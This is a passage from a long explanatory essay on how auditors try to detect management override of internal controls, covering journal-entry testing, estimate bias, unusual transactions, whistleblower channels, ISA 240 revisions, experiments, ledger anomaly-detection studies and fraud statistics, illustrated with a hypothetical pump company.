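|---|---|---|
| An unusual or seldom-used account | Nobody had used it for four years | Choose a busy account |
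| An author who rarely makes entries | Her own login | Tell a clerk to post it |
| A date at or after the period's end, with little explanation | 4 January, "reclass" | Post in October with a plausible description |
| Round numbers, or a repeated ending | $3,000,000 | Use sixteen uneven amounts that average $187,500 |

An auditor who filters for manual entries posted after the close to accounts with fewer than five postings a year might be left with a dozen entries, and can read them all. The PCAOB expects auditors to concentrate on the end of the period, when people often make false entries, and to consider whether to test the rest of the year too.

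Such filters make override harder for the finance chief even when she knows about them. Someone of her rank can normally do it easily, but to avoid every feature in the table, she would have to start in October, before she knew how far profit would fall short. She would also need sixteen believable descriptions and a clerk willing to type them.

### What a forged document would still hide

After finding the entry, the auditor examines the support for it. The finance chief hands him a memo from the head of engineering, which states that the company spent $3 million preparing sites for pumps it will deliver next year. Suppose the finance chief forged it. The auditor can still see the entry's amount, date, login and effect on the bonus, but the memo hides the fact he most needs to know, that the entry has no honest reason behind it.

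To get further, he needs evidence that she does not control. He can trace the $3 million to suppliers' invoices and bank payments, visit one of the sites, or ask the customers whether anyone prepared anything. Under the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text, he must keep control of such requests, and if management refuses to let him send one, that may be a warning sign. In one of the text's examples, an auditor wrote to a bank about a subsidiary's offshore account and learned that the account did not exist. He should doubt a reply that comes from an unfamiliar email address or lacks the chain of earlier messages, but a customer who has agreed to lie can send one that looks genuine.

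### Estimates

An executive can also raise profit by making optimistic estimates, without a false entry or a forged memo. When the pump company sells a pump, it sets money aside for the warranty claims it expects, so a lower estimate of those claims raises that year's profit. The PCAOB therefore requires the auditor to compare the previous year's significant estimates with what happened, and to consider whether the differences suggest bias.

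Here is how the warranty estimates might look over three years.

| Year of sale | Set aside for claims | Claims the company eventually paid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.0m | $4.1m | $0.9m too much |
| 2 | $5.2m | $4.4m | $0.8m too much |
| 3 | $3.1m | $4.8m | $1.7m too little |

The errors add up to zero, so an auditor who looked only at the average would see nothing wrong. But suppose the company beat its year 3 profit target by $0.6 million, and would have missed it by $1.1 million with a realistic estimate. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text describes this pattern, in which managers overstate reserves in some years and understate them in others to smooth earnings or reach a chosen figure.

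While auditing year 3, the auditor can compare only the earlier estimates with their outcomes, and those make management look cautious. He should worry that the estimate fell from $5.2 million to $3.1 million in the year the company needed the profit. The IAASB lists a change of method or assumption without new circumstances as an indicator of bias. If he finds such indicators, he has to reevaluate the company's estimates as a whole, and he may bring in someone with forensic skills.

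A forged engineering report could make the year 3 figure look reasonable for a while, but it could not change what the company later pays its customers. A comparison with outcomes is therefore hard to fake, but auditors can make it only after the company has issued the accounts. A new product has no past estimates to compare.

The PCAOB adds that the comparison is not meant to question the auditor's judgments in the earlier year. This assurance gives the auditor less reason to hide an earlier mistake.

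### Unusual transactions

On 29 December the pump company sells $6 million of pumps to a distributor formed in November. The PCAOB calls this a significant unusual transaction, meaning one outside the company's normal business or odd in its timing, size or nature. The auditor has to understand its business purpose, if any.

The auditor reads the contract and compares it with what managers told him. He checks whether the right people approved the sale under the company's own policies, and whether the distributor can afford $6 million of pumps. He would be more suspicious if the deal were needlessly complex, if the distributor had an undisclosed connection to the company's executives, or if the parties unwound the deal shortly after year-end. He should also notice if the sale pushes the company past a financial target, or if managers care more about how to account for it than about its economic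 substance.

The auditor needs to check both that a transaction was properly approved and that it had a genuine purpose. If the rules require the board to approve any sale above $5 million and the finance chief signed alone, he bypassed a control, even if the sale was genuine. A sale that the board did approve may still be a sham, because the finance chief may have misled the board or its members may not have asked about it. When an executive has wide authority, a check on approvals will often find no violation.

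The contract may be real, but a secret letter may allow the distributor to return every pump in January. The auditor can ask the distributor to confirm the terms and that no side agreement exists. He can also look at what happens after year-end. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text lists unusually high refunds or credit notes early in the next period among the relationships that may point to fraud. The returned pumps would have to go to a warehouse, where someone would probably record their arrival. However, the conspirators could delay the returns until the auditor has signed his report.

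### Surprise visits and tip-offs

A finance chief who has been through ten audits knows roughly which accounts the auditors test and how large an amount must be before they examine it. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text therefore requires an element of unpredictability in what auditors test, when and how much. They might test balances that are normally too small to matter, change their sampling method or visit a location without notice.

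Suppose the pump company has ten warehouses. If the auditor always visits the largest two, he won't discover stock missing from the other eight. If he picks two at random, each warehouse has a one-in-five chance of a visit. The PCAOB also suggests counting stock at every location on the same day, so that no one can move pumps between warehouses to have them counted twice. It further suggests looking inside boxes and checking for stacks that are hollow in the middle.

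Unpredictable testing partly addresses the problem that managers move a fraud to wherever auditors don't test. How much it helps depends on the auditor, because the IAASB lets auditors decide how unpredictable to be. An auditor could visit one different warehouse a year and plausibly claim to have complied.

The auditor might learn more from a tip-off than from any of these tests, since the clerk who posted the $400,000 payment already knows about it. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text requires the auditor to understand the company's whistleblower programme, if it has one, including how management and the board deal with allegations of fraud. At the pump company, he would want to know who reads the complaints. If the finance chief does, the clerk is unlikely to send one, so the auditor could not take an empty complaints file as a sign that there was no fraud.

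Auditors can understand a complaints programme without reading every complaint. The IAASB suggests inspecting the programme's files as one possible step once auditors have found or suspect fraud, which leaves open how much they should read before then. They must, however, ask managers, internal auditors and the board whether they know of any actual or alleged fraud.

The auditor also obtains signed statements, called written representations, from management and, where appropriate, the board. The signatories accept responsibility for controls against fraud and confirm that they have told the auditor about any fraud they know of or suspect, and about any allegations of fraud from employees, former employees, analysts or regulators.

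A finance chief who has forged a memo will also sign a false statement, so her signature is hardly evidence against override. Requiring signed statements is more useful with the people around her. A chief executive who has heard a rumour and avoided thinking about it now has to disclose it or lie in writing. If the auditor later discovers fraud, he must reconsider how much he can rely on everything management has told him.

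### Who hears about it

Auditors normally report a suspected fraud to someone at least one level above the people who seem to be involved. If the finance chief is suspected, that person would be the chief executive, who may have ordered the fraud. The PCAOB therefore requires auditors to report any fraud involving senior management, whatever its size, directly to the audit committee before issuing the audit report. An executive who falsifies even $2,000 of expenses gives the auditor reason to doubt every explanation and document she has provided.

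Under the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text, the auditor must also discuss with the board the further work needed to finish the audit. If the fraud or management's response to it is serious enough, the auditor may consider resigning where the law allows.

In the United States, the auditor may also have to report certain illegal acts outside the company, to the securities regulator. A company that changes its auditor may have to disclose that a possible fraud led to the change or was a source of disagreement. The PCAOB notes that the outgoing auditor may also have to tell the next auditor about the possible fraud, if asked. These duties begin only after the auditor has found signs of fraud or another illegal act.

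### What changes in December 2026

The IAASB's revised fraud standard, ISA 240 (Revised), will first apply to calendar-year companies in their 2027 audits, and the auditors' reports will appear in 2028.

The revised standard keeps the three procedures. It will also explicitly require auditors to obtain evidence that the population of journal entries is complete and to understand the company's whistleblower programme. The IAASB's draft had mentioned whistleblower programmes only as guidance. Some respondents wanted to keep it that way because they feared auditors would treat the lack of a programme as a control failure at every company, however small. The IAASB made it a requirement anyway, but only for companies that have a programme.

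Auditors must now build unpredictability into their tests of particular accounts as well as their overall approach. Near the end of the audit, they must also reconsider whether their assessment of fraud risk still holds and whether they have enough evidence. They must look into every suspected fraud they come across, at least far enough to tell whether it is clearly trivial. They cannot set an allegation aside merely because the sum seems small, since they do not know the true amount until they understand what happened.

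The IAASB's most contentious change was to delete the old standard's statement that auditors, without reason to believe otherwise, "may accept records and documents as genuine". Accounting firms and professional bodies generally objected that readers would think auditors had a new duty to authenticate documents. Regulators generally wanted to delete the same idea from ISA 200 too, the standard that sets out the general aims of an audit. The IAASB left that question to another project. For now the idea remains in ISA 200 and auditors still have no duty to search for forgeries, so the deletion will probably affect the tone of their work more than the procedures they perform.

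The IAASB also refused to ask auditors for a "suspicious mindset", saying this would blur the difference between an audit and a forensic inquiry. It declined to list auditors' lack of certain powers, such as seizing documents and interrogating people, among the limits of an audit. When a few respondents asked it to state that auditors are not responsible for detecting fraud, it answered that finding material misstatements is part of the job whether they come from fraud or error.

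Readers of the accounts will see one difference, in the "key audit matters" that auditors of listed companies describe in their reports. These are the issues that mattered most in the audit, and any that concern fraud will need a heading that makes this clear. The IAASB's draft would also have required auditors to state when they had no fraud-related matters to report. The board dropped this requirement partly because readers might take the statement as a stronger assurance than an audit can give. If someone reports that a search for override found nothing, at an AI company or elsewhere, readers could make the same mistake.

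### Controls over override in US audits

At many US public companies, the auditor also gives an opinion on whether the controls over financial reporting are effective. The PCAOB's standard for this work, *AS 2201*, requires the auditor to evaluate whether the company has controls that address the risk of management override of its other controls. The PCAOB's examples include controls over late or unusual journal entries, significant estimates and unusual transactions, which are much the same areas that the three procedures cover. They also include controls over dealings with related parties, such as a business that an executive owns, and controls that reduce the pressure on managers to falsify results.

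At the pump company, such a control might automatically notify the head of internal audit and the chair of the audit committee whenever the finance chief posts an entry. She must not be able to switch it off. If nobody reviews her entries, the auditor may conclude that the company has a material weakness, which means its controls cannot count as effective. He can conclude this even if she has never posted a false entry, because a material weakness can exist while the accounts are correct.

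The auditor's opinion covers only the state of the controls at the end of the year. If the finance chief disabled the messages in June and restored them in September, they could be working properly on 31 December, though the auditor might still learn of the gap from his other tests.

The PCAOB considers controls against override especially important at smaller companies, where senior managers often operate controls themselves and are more involved in preparing the accounts. Such a company might rely on close oversight by its audit committee instead of more elaborate controls. The auditor must always assess whether the board or the audit committee understands and exercises its oversight responsibility.

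### When the safeguard is the board

So a good deal depends on the audit committee, which hears about fraud by executives and may be the main control over them. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) wrote its guidance for the members of these committees. The full title of the AICPA's *Management override of internal controls* (2005), which it updated in 2016, describes override as the "Achilles' heel of fraud prevention". As Accounting Today's *AICPA Issues Guidance on Management Override Of Internal Controls, Whistleblower Issues* reported, it recommends six actions:

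1. Stay sceptical, and accept that override could happen here whatever the members think of the executives.
2. Understand the business well enough to notice when its results look wrong.
3. Brainstorm about how executives could commit fraud and hide it.
4. Use the company's code of conduct to judge its culture, for example by finding out whether staff think their bosses follow it.
5. Cultivate a vigorous whistleblower programme.
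6. Build a broad network of information that includes internal and external auditors, the committee that sets executives' pay, and key employees.

The last two probably help most against a determined finance chief, because they give the committee information that has not passed through her. Without it, even a sceptical committee has little basis for questioning her reports. One participant quoted in Tapestry Networks' *Combating Corporate Reporting Fraud Final Report* (2024), which draws on the views of audit committee chairs, thought that auditors and boards would struggle to spot a very complex fraud "without inside intelligence". The chairs repeatedly called culture the most important factor in combating fraud, but boards can find it difficult to get an accurate picture of it, so the fourth action may be the hardest to carry out.

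All six safeguards assume an audit committee that wants to find overrides. ASIS International's *Tips for Tightening Fraud Controls* (2006) blames huge fraud losses on boards that deferred to management and were unwilling or unable to investigate an override. It also cites two partners at the accounting firm KPMG, who observed that some of the largest US companies had begun to make their audit committees directly responsible for looking for overrides. The article gives no figures for either claim, but deference to management would plausibly make the safeguards ineffective.

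Suppose the pump company's founder is its chief executive and filled the board with his friends. The company has a whistleblower programme and an audit committee that meets on schedule and receives the auditor's reports, but the committee's chair tells the founder whatever he hears. Within a day, the founder learns of a complaint about the finance chief, who reports to him, and of what the auditor suspects and plans to test next. If every board member also helps to run the company, the board is not even formally separate from management.

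The auditor can still carry out his own procedures without the board's goodwill. He can search the journal entries, write to customers and count the pumps. If he realises that the committee exercises no real oversight, he counts that against the company when he assesses its controls. He can also refuse to give a clean opinion, or resign, and in the United States some of what he knows may then have to be reported to the regulator. But he is less likely to find anything to report under such a board, because the employees who could have pointed him to the right entry have learned that complaints go straight to the founder.

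## Experiments, data tests and inspections of these procedures

An audit can miss an override because the auditor does the work badly, for example by filtering the journal entries and never reading the dozen that come up. Better work would fix that, but it would not help when the auditor does everything the standards require and still finds nothing, because the entry looks ordinary and every document behind it agrees.

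If a badly performed procedure finds nothing, the chance of catching an override is

P(caught) = P(done properly) × P(caught | done properly).

Suppose, using invented figures, that auditors do the work properly 60% of the time and that properly done work catches half of all overrides. They would then catch 30% of overrides. If they always did the work properly, they would still catch only 50%. Inspections mainly provide evidence about how often auditors do the work properly, and data tests about how many overrides properly done work catches. Experiments with auditors provide a little evidence about both.

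### Experiments with auditors

Noticing a fraud risk doesn't help much if the auditor then runs the same tests as last year. Hoffman and Zimbelman (2009), in *Do Strategic Reasoning and Brainstorming Help Auditors Change Their Standard Audit Procedures*, start from a finding by PCAOB inspectors, consistent with earlier academic research, that auditors fail to change their standard procedures effectively in response to fraud risk. Hoffman and Zimbelman studied two possible remedies. One is strategic reasoning, in which the auditor considers what managers expect the auditor to do and how they will respond. The other is brainstorming about fraud, which the standards already require on every audit.

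*Auditors’ Use of Brainstorming in the Consideration of Fraud* draws on a field survey of brainstorming sessions in 179 audits. The auditors who responded reported that the quality of the sessions varied considerably. The survey gives some evidence that auditors' assessments of fraud risk follow the warning signs more closely after a good session. But these auditors were describing their own sessions, and auditors still have to turn a better risk assessment into better tests.

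Bowlin (2011) tested strategic reasoning more directly in *Risk-Based Auditing, Strategic Prompts, and Auditor Sensitivity*. Participants played managers and auditors in a game where some accounts had a high risk of misstatement, for reasons unrelated to anyone's strategy, and others had a low risk. Auditors normally put most of their effort into the high-risk accounts, as risk-based auditing intends, and managers exploited this by overriding the low-risk accounts more often. When Bowlin asked some auditors to predict what managers expected of them and how managers would respond, those auditors put more effort into the low-risk accounts.

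*Can strategic reasoning prompts improve auditors' sensitivity to fraud risk?* describes a very similar game, possibly the same one, so it should not count as an independent replication. Prompted auditors did more work in total, and almost all of the extra work was on low-risk accounts. Auditors also did more work when they had a larger budget, but the relative effect of the prompt stayed about the same.

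At the pump company, such a prompt might lead the auditor to ask where the finance chief expects him to look, and then to test a few accounts he had planned to skip. This takes little effort. But the prompt probably works better in a game, where every player knows the other side may cheat, than in the tenth audit of a company whose managers have always been pleasant.

Bloomfield also found in laboratory experiments that people acting as auditors have more trouble assessing fraud risk when the best strategy depends heavily on that assessment. They had particular difficulty when they faced high legal liability and the company had strong controls. This casts doubt on the assumption, in the game models discussed earlier, that the auditor judges the risk accurately. It also suggests that auditors may be worst at judging fraud risk in companies where override is one of the few ways left to commit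 fraud.

Auditors also have to judge what executives tell them. Hobson, Mayew and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Experienced Auditors’ Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives*, gave experienced auditors randomly assigned statements by chief executives of fraud and non-fraud companies, taken from earnings conference calls. They also told some auditors that signs of cognitive dissonance in speech, the discomfort of saying what one knows to be false, can help reveal deception. Auditors who did not receive this instruction were less accurate about the fraud companies than about the others. The instruction eliminated this gap and led auditors to describe warning signs at the fraud companies more fully.

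The researchers attribute this to experience. Peecher, one of them, told the Illinois News Bureau that new auditors tend to see fraud where there is none and over time learn to avoid false accusations, perhaps too well. He added that the prompt works only for auditors with experience and ability.

The experiment's measure of fraud is imperfect. According to Ciciora (2017), the "fraud" companies were ones later linked to fraud, a regulator's investigation or a class-action lawsuit, and a company can attract a lawsuit without its chief executive having lied on that call. Fraud is also rare in practice. If, for illustration, one chief executive in 100 is lying, and a prompted auditor doubts 60% of the liars and 20% of the honest ones, only about 3% of the executives he doubts are lying. A suspicious voice is therefore a reason to run another test, but not much more.

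Training may also help. In an article on how audit seniors respond to fraud risk, Goizueta Business School (2012) quotes a recommendation to train auditors to target their tests, and perhaps to recognise the patterns of risk factors that accompany particular fraud schemes.

Bowlin's and Hobson's experiments support the view that auditors miss some fraud they could have caught, since a short prompt changed what the auditors did. These experiments can show that better thinking helps, but because they have to include something for the auditor to find, they provide little evidence about how often real executives leave anything to find.

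### Tests on ledgers

Data tests avoid the problem of auditors' psychology by having software search the entries, but researchers face two other obstacles. First, companies rarely share their ledgers. Debreceny and Gray (2010), who obtained the journal entries of 29 organisations for *Data mining journal entries for fraud detection*, suggest that this may be why they found no earlier published research of the kind. Second, nobody knows which entries in a real ledger are false, and *Anomaly Detection in Double-entry Bookkeeping Data by Federated Learning System* (2025) calls extensive labelling practically infeasible. Most researchers therefore plant odd entries themselves and count how many the software finds.

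Debreceny and Gray looked for unusual patterns in the digits of the amounts. In many kinds of financial data, the share of amounts that begin with the two digits d is close to log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is known as Benford's law. About 4.1% of amounts should begin with 10, and 0.4% with 99. People who invent many amounts usually disturb this pattern.

In *Using Benford's Law to reveal journal entry irregularities* (Journal of Accountancy, 2022), Nigrini tested the idea on 493,621 real amounts from 29 organisations. He added 49,000 invented amounts between $2,000 and $4,999 to imitate a fraud whose perpetrators kept every false entry below the auditors' $5,000 testing threshold. He then counted runs, which are stretches of neighbouring digit pairs that are all more common, or all less common, than Benford's law predicts. False entries in a narrow range make runs longer, so there are fewer of them.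 The real data had 37 runs, just above the 35 at which he suggests an auditor should start to worry. Adding the false entries reduced the number to 19, and adding another 49,000 reduced it to 11.

Those first 49,000 entries would add up to roughly $170 million. To raise profit by $3 million in the same way, the pump company's finance chief would need fewer than 900 entries, or under 0.2% of a ledger that size. Linville found in *The Problem Of False Negative Results In The Use Of Digit Analysis* that common digit tests fail unless suspicious items exceed about 10% of the population, although graduate students invented the data he used. Digit tests can therefore expose falsification on a huge scale but are close to useless for detecting a single false entry.

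These tests also raise false alarms. Nigrini tested an electricity company's invoices and found 6,022 payments of exactly $50, which the company explained as refunds of customers' deposits. An auditor would have to check that explanation. In *Data Mining Journal Entries for Fraud Detection*, Show, Pan and Suwardy (2016) repeated Debreceny and Gray's analysis on other organisations and also warned against relying on Benford's law alone, because it could raise false alarms.

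**Anomaly scores.** Newer methods consider the whole entry, including its account, user and date. Schreyer, Sattarov and colleagues (2017), in *Detection of Anomalies in Large-Scale Accounting Data using Deep Autoencoder Networks*, trained a neural network to compress each entry into a few numbers and then rebuild it. The network learns the company's common patterns, such as which accounts usually appear together, so it rebuilds ordinary entries well and strange ones badly. Each entry then receives a score:

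score = α × RE + (1 − α) × AP.

RE is the rebuilding error, scaled from 0 to 1, and picks up unusual combinations of common values. AP, on the same scale, is meant to pick up values that are rare in themselves, such as a seldom-used account. The weight α balances the two. With α at 0.3, an entry with an error of 0.8 and a rarity of 0.3 would score 0.45. (As printed, the paper's formula for AP rises when values are more common, which looks like a slip.)

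Schreyer and colleagues planted 95 anomalies in a year of one company's real ledger, which had 307,457 lines, and 100 in a year of another's, which had 172,990. Their best network flagged 482 lines in the first ledger and 1,080 in the second, including every planted anomaly. The simplest network they tried flagged 49,897 lines in the second ledger. But they considered only networks that caught all the planted anomalies, and auditors could not choose software that way because they don't know which entries are false.

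Some of the false alarms were useful. Schreyer and colleagues reviewed the flagged lines they had not planted and found postings to the wrong account, entries with no currency and rent payments that differed slightly from the usual amount. They do not call any of these fraud, but an auditor would want to know about them because they can indicate weak controls.

Auditors mostly select entries with fixed rules, such as "posted at a weekend". Gronewald, Rombach and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly Detection in General Ledger Data*, tested four such rules on an artificial ledger with 51,076 entries, 573 of which they had made anomalous. The rules flagged all 573, along with 10,019 normal entries. Catching all 573 means little, because the researchers had planted anomalies only among entries that the rules would select.

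They then gave the results of the rules to an isolation forest, a program that splits the data at random until each entry stands alone and treats entries that separate quickly as anomalous. The combination still caught every anomaly, with 1,881 false alarms. Keeping only the entries that the rules and the program had flagged independently reduced false alarms to 1,214 but missed 19 anomalies.

*Machine learning for journal entry testing* (Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev, 2026) reports the most informative recent test, which examines what an auditor would find by reading only the top of a program's ranked list of entries. The test used four real ledgers with five types of planted anomaly, and an artificial ledger of 102,429 entries, 850 of them anomalous. On the artificial ledger, the best of nine programs for an auditor reading 1,000 entries measured how far each entry lay from its fifth-nearest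 neighbour. The auditor would find 215 of the 850 anomalies.

| Test | Planted anomalies | Entries or lines to read | Anomalies found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schreyer and colleagues, first ledger | 95 | 482 | 95 | 387 |
| Schreyer and colleagues, second ledger | 100 | 1,080 | 100 | 980 |
| Gronewald and colleagues, rules alone | 573 | 10,592 | 573 | 10,019 |
| Gronewald and colleagues, isolation forest with rule results | 573 | 2,454 | 573 | 1,881 |
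| Gronewald and colleagues, fifth-nearest neighbour | 850 | 1,000 | 215 | 785 |

These figures overstate how well the software would work on a ledger with few false entries, because the researchers planted dozens or hundreds of anomalies. The number of false alarms depends mostly on the innocent entries, so it would hardly fall if the ledger contained only one override. An auditor using the isolation forest on such a ledger would have to read about 1,900 innocent entries to find the false one, which would take more than 300 hours at ten minutes each. The auditor could read only the entries with the highest scores, but an executive's false entry might not be among them. On the artificial ledger in the October study, at least 96 of the 100 top-ranked entries for five of the nine programs were legitimate entries on rarely used accounts such as wages, rent and utilities.

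A program can also have a high hit rate while finding mostly one type of anomaly. In the largest real ledger, with about 280,000 postings, three programs each found 98 anomalies in the first 100 postings they listed. For each program, at least 95 of the 98 were postings to an account that nobody had used before. An auditor relying on such a list would have tested for one kind of fraud and almost nothing else.

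Some of these gaps come from choices that a programmer could change. The researchers coded the main account of each posting so that a new account stood out, and on the three smaller ledgers the same three programs found every such account. They coded the account on the other side of the posting mostly by how often it appeared, and no program found more than 15% of the new accounts there.

Twenty entries in the artificial ledger recorded a payment against an unrelated transaction. Each looked normal by itself, and none of the nine programs found more than 5% of them in its first 1,000 entries. Even a program that the researchers had trained on the correct answers found none. When they compared each payment with the transaction it referred to, all 20 came within the first 1,000. This shows that the ledger contained the evidence, but not that an auditor would have thought of the check, because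 the researchers devised it afterwards, knowing what was wrong.

Feedback from an auditor mainly helped the software find more anomalies of the types he had already found. The researchers simulated an auditor who reviewed 100 entries in batches of 25 while the software learned from his verdicts. On the artificial ledger he found 68 anomalies on average, compared with 40 without learning, but the number of types he saw rose only from 2.7 to 3.0 out of eight.

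Data tests thus give some support to the idea that a procedure can be unable to reveal an override, however carefully the auditor performs it. They don't show how common this is, because planted anomalies are designed to be odd, while a competent executive tries to make her entries look ordinary. If the pump company's finance chief lowers the warranty estimate through the usual account at the usual time of year, a score based on oddness is unlikely to expose her, though the auditor might still catch her by reviewing the estimate itself. Searching the ledger also won't find adjustments that executives make directly in the draft financial statements, and Nigrini recommends that auditors test all of those.

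### What inspectors find

PCAOB inspectors review how firms have carried out their audits. The PCAOB staff's *Audit Focus* (January 2025), a short paper on journal entries, says inspectors continue to find "a large number of deficiencies" in audit work on these entries. It lists five common deficiencies at firms that audit smaller public companies, any of which could let the pump company's $3 million year-end entry through.

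| What auditors failed to do | How the $3 million entry could escape |
|---|---|
| Understand how entries reach the accounts and what controls apply | The auditor never learns that nobody approves the finance chief's entries |
| Identify and select entries to test for fraud | Nobody looks for it |
| Test whether the list of entries is complete | She leaves it off the list |
| Test entries that met their own fraud criteria, or justify testing only some | The filter picks it out, but nobody examines the support |
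| Show how the standard's risk factors led to their criteria | The filter looks for the wrong features |

These are basic omissions, not failures to spot a skilled forgery or a customer's lie, so they are good evidence that some auditors do the work badly. But the paper gives no rates and does not cover the auditors of large companies. An auditor can also make any of these omissions at a company whose accounts are honest, so a deficiency does not mean that the auditor missed a fraud.

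The fourth deficiency partly connects the two explanations. If a filter produces thousands of entries, an auditor will be tempted to read only a few. Gronewald and colleagues note that the IAASB accepts that auditors may follow up only a selection of what automated tools flag. The PCAOB wants an appropriate reason for leaving the rest. Some firms require staff to consult a colleague before testing only part of the flagged entries. A poor filter can therefore lead to poor follow-up, and fewer false alarms might improve both.

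In October 2022 the chief accountant's staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, also criticised auditors in a statement called *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*. It says PCAOB inspections consistently raise concerns about auditors' scepticism and their responses to fraud risks. Some auditors had only asked questions where they should also have tested records, and some had not told the audit committee about fraud risks. In enforcement cases, the SEC had accused auditors of ignoring red flags and contradictory information. The statement represents staff views and has no legal force.

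It also suggests that auditors might do poor work because managers insist on tight deadlines or press for lower fees, and because audit firms may evaluate junior staff in ways that discourage scepticism. The SEC staff advise auditors to respond to a fraud risk by reconsidering which tests to run, rather than merely taking a larger sample. This advice fits the earlier arithmetic on sampling.

Inspections provide much less evidence about procedures that cannot expose an override. An inspector compares the auditor's work with the standards, so if the auditor did everything they require and still missed a well-hidden override, the inspector has no deficiency to report. A long list of deficiencies therefore cannot show that poor work causes most missed overrides. To find that out, someone would have to examine audits that missed an override discovered later and determine whether the required work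 would have exposed it.

The SEC staff were especially troubled by reports that auditors often begin discussions of fraud by explaining what they are not responsible for. The staff think this attitude could weaken scepticism and make auditors less likely to detect fraud. This effect is plausible, but the staff do not provide any measurements of it.

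## What fraud statistics show about who catches executives

Inspectors judge how auditors worked, whether or not anyone at the company cheated. Researchers can also start with frauds that came to light and ask who found them. External auditors do badly by this measure, though how badly depends on which frauds a study includes. No study can count the frauds that executives decided not to risk because they expected an audit.

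### Tips, thefts and the 2% figure

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys investigators every two years about people who defraud the organisations they work for. The latest edition, *Occupational Fraud 2026*, covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries. Although 83% of the victim organisations had an external audit of their financial statements, external auditors were the first to detect 2% of the frauds. Tips exposed 43%, the same share as in the 2024 edition, and more than half of those tips came from employees. Internal auditors found 15%, and managers found 13% through reviews.

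Investigators blamed 19% of the cases mainly on someone overriding existing controls. That figure covers more than management override, because investigators gave this answer about as often for junior staff as for owners and executives. Owners and executives committed 16% of the frauds, and investigators attributed about a fifth of those to override, so override at the top accounts for only about 3% of all cases. The true share may be higher, because each investigator named one main weakness, and some chose "poor tone at the top" for executives who may also have overridden a control.

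The median loss from fraud was $475,000 when an owner or executive was responsible and $50,000 when a junior employee was. Frauds by owners and executives also lasted longer, with a median of 23 months compared with 8 months, so an annual auditor would usually have had two year-ends at which to notice them.

Still, the 2% figure is a poor measure of financial audits, because auditors look for misstatements large enough to matter to readers of the accounts. Suppose the pump company makes an annual profit of about $20 million and its auditor sets that level at $1 million. Only 20% of the cases in the survey cost $1 million or more, and half cost less than $104,000. False financial statements were involved in 6% of cases, and an invented journal entry in 9%. Most of the rest were thefts and bribes that an auditor could miss without doing anything wrong.

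The choice of respondents probably also lowers the auditors' share. ACFE asked each investigator for the largest case they had recently completed. Most respondents worked in-house, and only 2% were external auditors by occupation. If an outside auditor finds a false figure and the company quietly corrects it, a fraud examiner may never hear about the case.

The few frauds that external auditors found first seem to have been larger than those found through tips. One of the survey's tables gives a median loss of $334,000 for the frauds auditors found and $138,000 for those found through tips, though it includes only 37 cases from external audits, and a chart elsewhere in the survey gives somewhat different amounts.

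### Who exposes frauds at large companies

Large listed companies offer a fairer test, because a fraud there is more likely to be big enough to matter to an auditor. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied frauds that came to light at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. The detailed figures here come from their 2009 draft.

Dyck and colleagues started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and kept those against US companies with at least $750 million in assets. They excluded suits that judges had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million, along with some other types of case, which left 216 alleged frauds. For each one, they read about 800 news articles to identify who had first brought it to light. In roughly a third of the cases, it was the company's own board or managers. They set these aside and compared the outsiders and employees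 who exposed the other 152.

Employees exposed 17% of these cases, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5%. Journalists and industry regulators each exposed 13%. Auditors exposed 10.5%, or about 16 cases, and the SEC exposed 7%.

The auditors' share depends partly on who gets the credit. Several people may help expose a fraud, and the researchers looked for the one who began exposing it. For Enron, they credited a regional edition of the *Wall Street Journal* instead of the employee whom the press called the whistleblower. The 2007 draft by Dyck and colleagues had put the auditors' share at 14%. The sample also includes frauds unrelated to accounting, which an auditor has little reason to find.

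The share of frauds exposed by auditors rose from 6% to 24% after 2002. That year Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law on corporate fraud, and a new auditing standard gave auditors more responsibility for detecting fraud. If the new rules caused the rise, auditors had previously missed or kept quiet about frauds they could have exposed. But auditors were also frightened after Enron, and many companies had just changed auditor, so some of the improvement may have been temporary.

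Auditors had a financial reason to keep quiet. Half of those who exposed a fraud lost the client around that time, compared with about 15% of those who audited a fraudulent company but didn't expose the fraud. Because auditors exposed so few frauds, the first figure comes from a handful of companies, and some of the auditors may have resigned rather than been dismissed. The gap still gives some support to the theoretical worry that an auditor who notices a fraud may prefer not to report it.

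Employees often fared worse. Of those who gave their names, 82% said that they had been fired, had left under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. In health care, however, employees exposed 41% of frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Under US law, people who report fraud against the government receive a share of the money recovered, and the government is a major customer of health-care companies. At the pump company, the clerk who posted the $400,000 payment would probably weigh a similar reward against the risk to her job, while the auditor would first have to find the payment.

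### The opinions auditors had signed

*Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Beasley, Carcello and colleagues, 2010), a study sponsored by COSO, shows how often the people responsible for a company's controls were implicated in its fraud, which studies of who found the fraud do not show. It covers 347 companies that the SEC accused of fraudulent reporting in accounting enforcement releases issued from 1998 to 2007. The SEC named the chief executive in 72% of cases and the finance chief in 65%. It named at least one of them in 89%, which implies that it named both in about 48%.

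In almost half of these cases, the chief executive and the finance chief were both alleged to have taken part, so an auditor who told the chief executive about suspicions of the finance chief would have been telling another alleged participant. This is a good argument for the rule that auditors report such suspicions to the audit committee.

These are allegations, and most of the accused neither admitted nor denied them. The SEC has limited staff and may favour cases it expects to win, so executives' share of all accounting fraud could be higher or lower than 89%. Even so, the study measures something much closer to management override than the ACFE survey does.

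Nearly all the companies had received a clean audit opinion on their last set of false accounts. The frauds were large enough for an audit to consider. The median amount was $12.05 million, while the median company had revenue of just under $100 million. The median fraud lasted two years. Using a large accounting firm offered little protection. The biggest firms audited 79% of the companies the SEC accused of fraud and 83% of similar companies it had not accused.

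However, the finding about clean opinions is close to circular. If an auditor discovers a fraud before signing, he can insist that the company correct the accounts, and the company never publishes the false version. A study of published false accounts would therefore find clean opinions on nearly all of them, whether auditors stop one fraud in ten or nine in ten. The finding proves that a company can have a clean opinion while its top executives commit a large fraud, but it cannot show how often auditors fail to catch fraud.

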